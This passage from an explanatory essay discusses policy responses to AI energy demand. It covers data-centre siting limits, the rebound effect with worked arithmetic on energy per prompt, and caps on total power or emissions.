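Limits on where data centres can be built protect local land, water and grid capacity more reliably than published forecasts, although developers may build in another country with dirtier electricity. In 2022 the Dutch government blocked new data centres larger than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts in nearly all of the country. California's data-centre laws require information about water and also charge projects for some of the infrastructure they need.

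Direct measures need enforcement too, and a badly chosen ban or standard can block useful systems for years. Governments also need some information to check whether a company has complied. But a company cannot comply with a direct rule just by reporting accurately that it is causing harm.

### When efficiency leads to more use

Labels and efficiency standards both aim to reduce the energy used for each task. Total use also depends on how many tasks people run:

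total energy = number of prompts × energy per prompt.

Greater efficiency usually makes a service cheaper to provide, which can increase its use. Economists call this the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme form of it in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. The size of the effect is

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving).

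Suppose a developer halves the energy per prompt and people respond by sending 40% more prompts. Total energy use falls to 0.5 × 1.4 = 70% of its earlier level. The expected saving was 50% and the actual saving is 30%, so the rebound is 40% of the expected saving. If prompts more than doubled, the rebound would exceed 100% and total energy use would rise.

The same arithmetic applies to the energy label. If the efficient model in Klesel and Messer's experiment had really used a tenth of the energy of the other, the shift from 4.7% to 39.3% of users would have cut average energy per prompt by about a third. A 48% increase in prompts would then have cancelled the saving. Klesel and Messer found no sign that people who chose the efficient model used it more, but their study had very little chance of detecting a difference, and it covered only a single session, so it could not measure habits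 that form over months.

People use AI more partly because it has become more capable, and much of that growth would have happened without any gain in efficiency, so rising electricity use at AI companies does not by itself prove a large rebound. Many users pay a fixed subscription or nothing, so they never see a lower price per prompt. The rebound may come mainly from developers, who can use the freed chips to offer longer answers, generate video or run agents for hours. Outsiders cannot measure the rebound well while companies publish energy per prompt but not the number of prompts.

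A limit on total use avoids the problem. If a local authority caps the power a data centre may draw, the operator can use efficiency gains to serve more people but cannot exceed the cap. The EU's emissions trading system similarly limits the total that power stations and other covered industries may emit. Extra electricity demand from AI then raises the price of emission permits rather than total emissions, as long as governments don't loosen the cap in response. Factories and households pay part of the cost.
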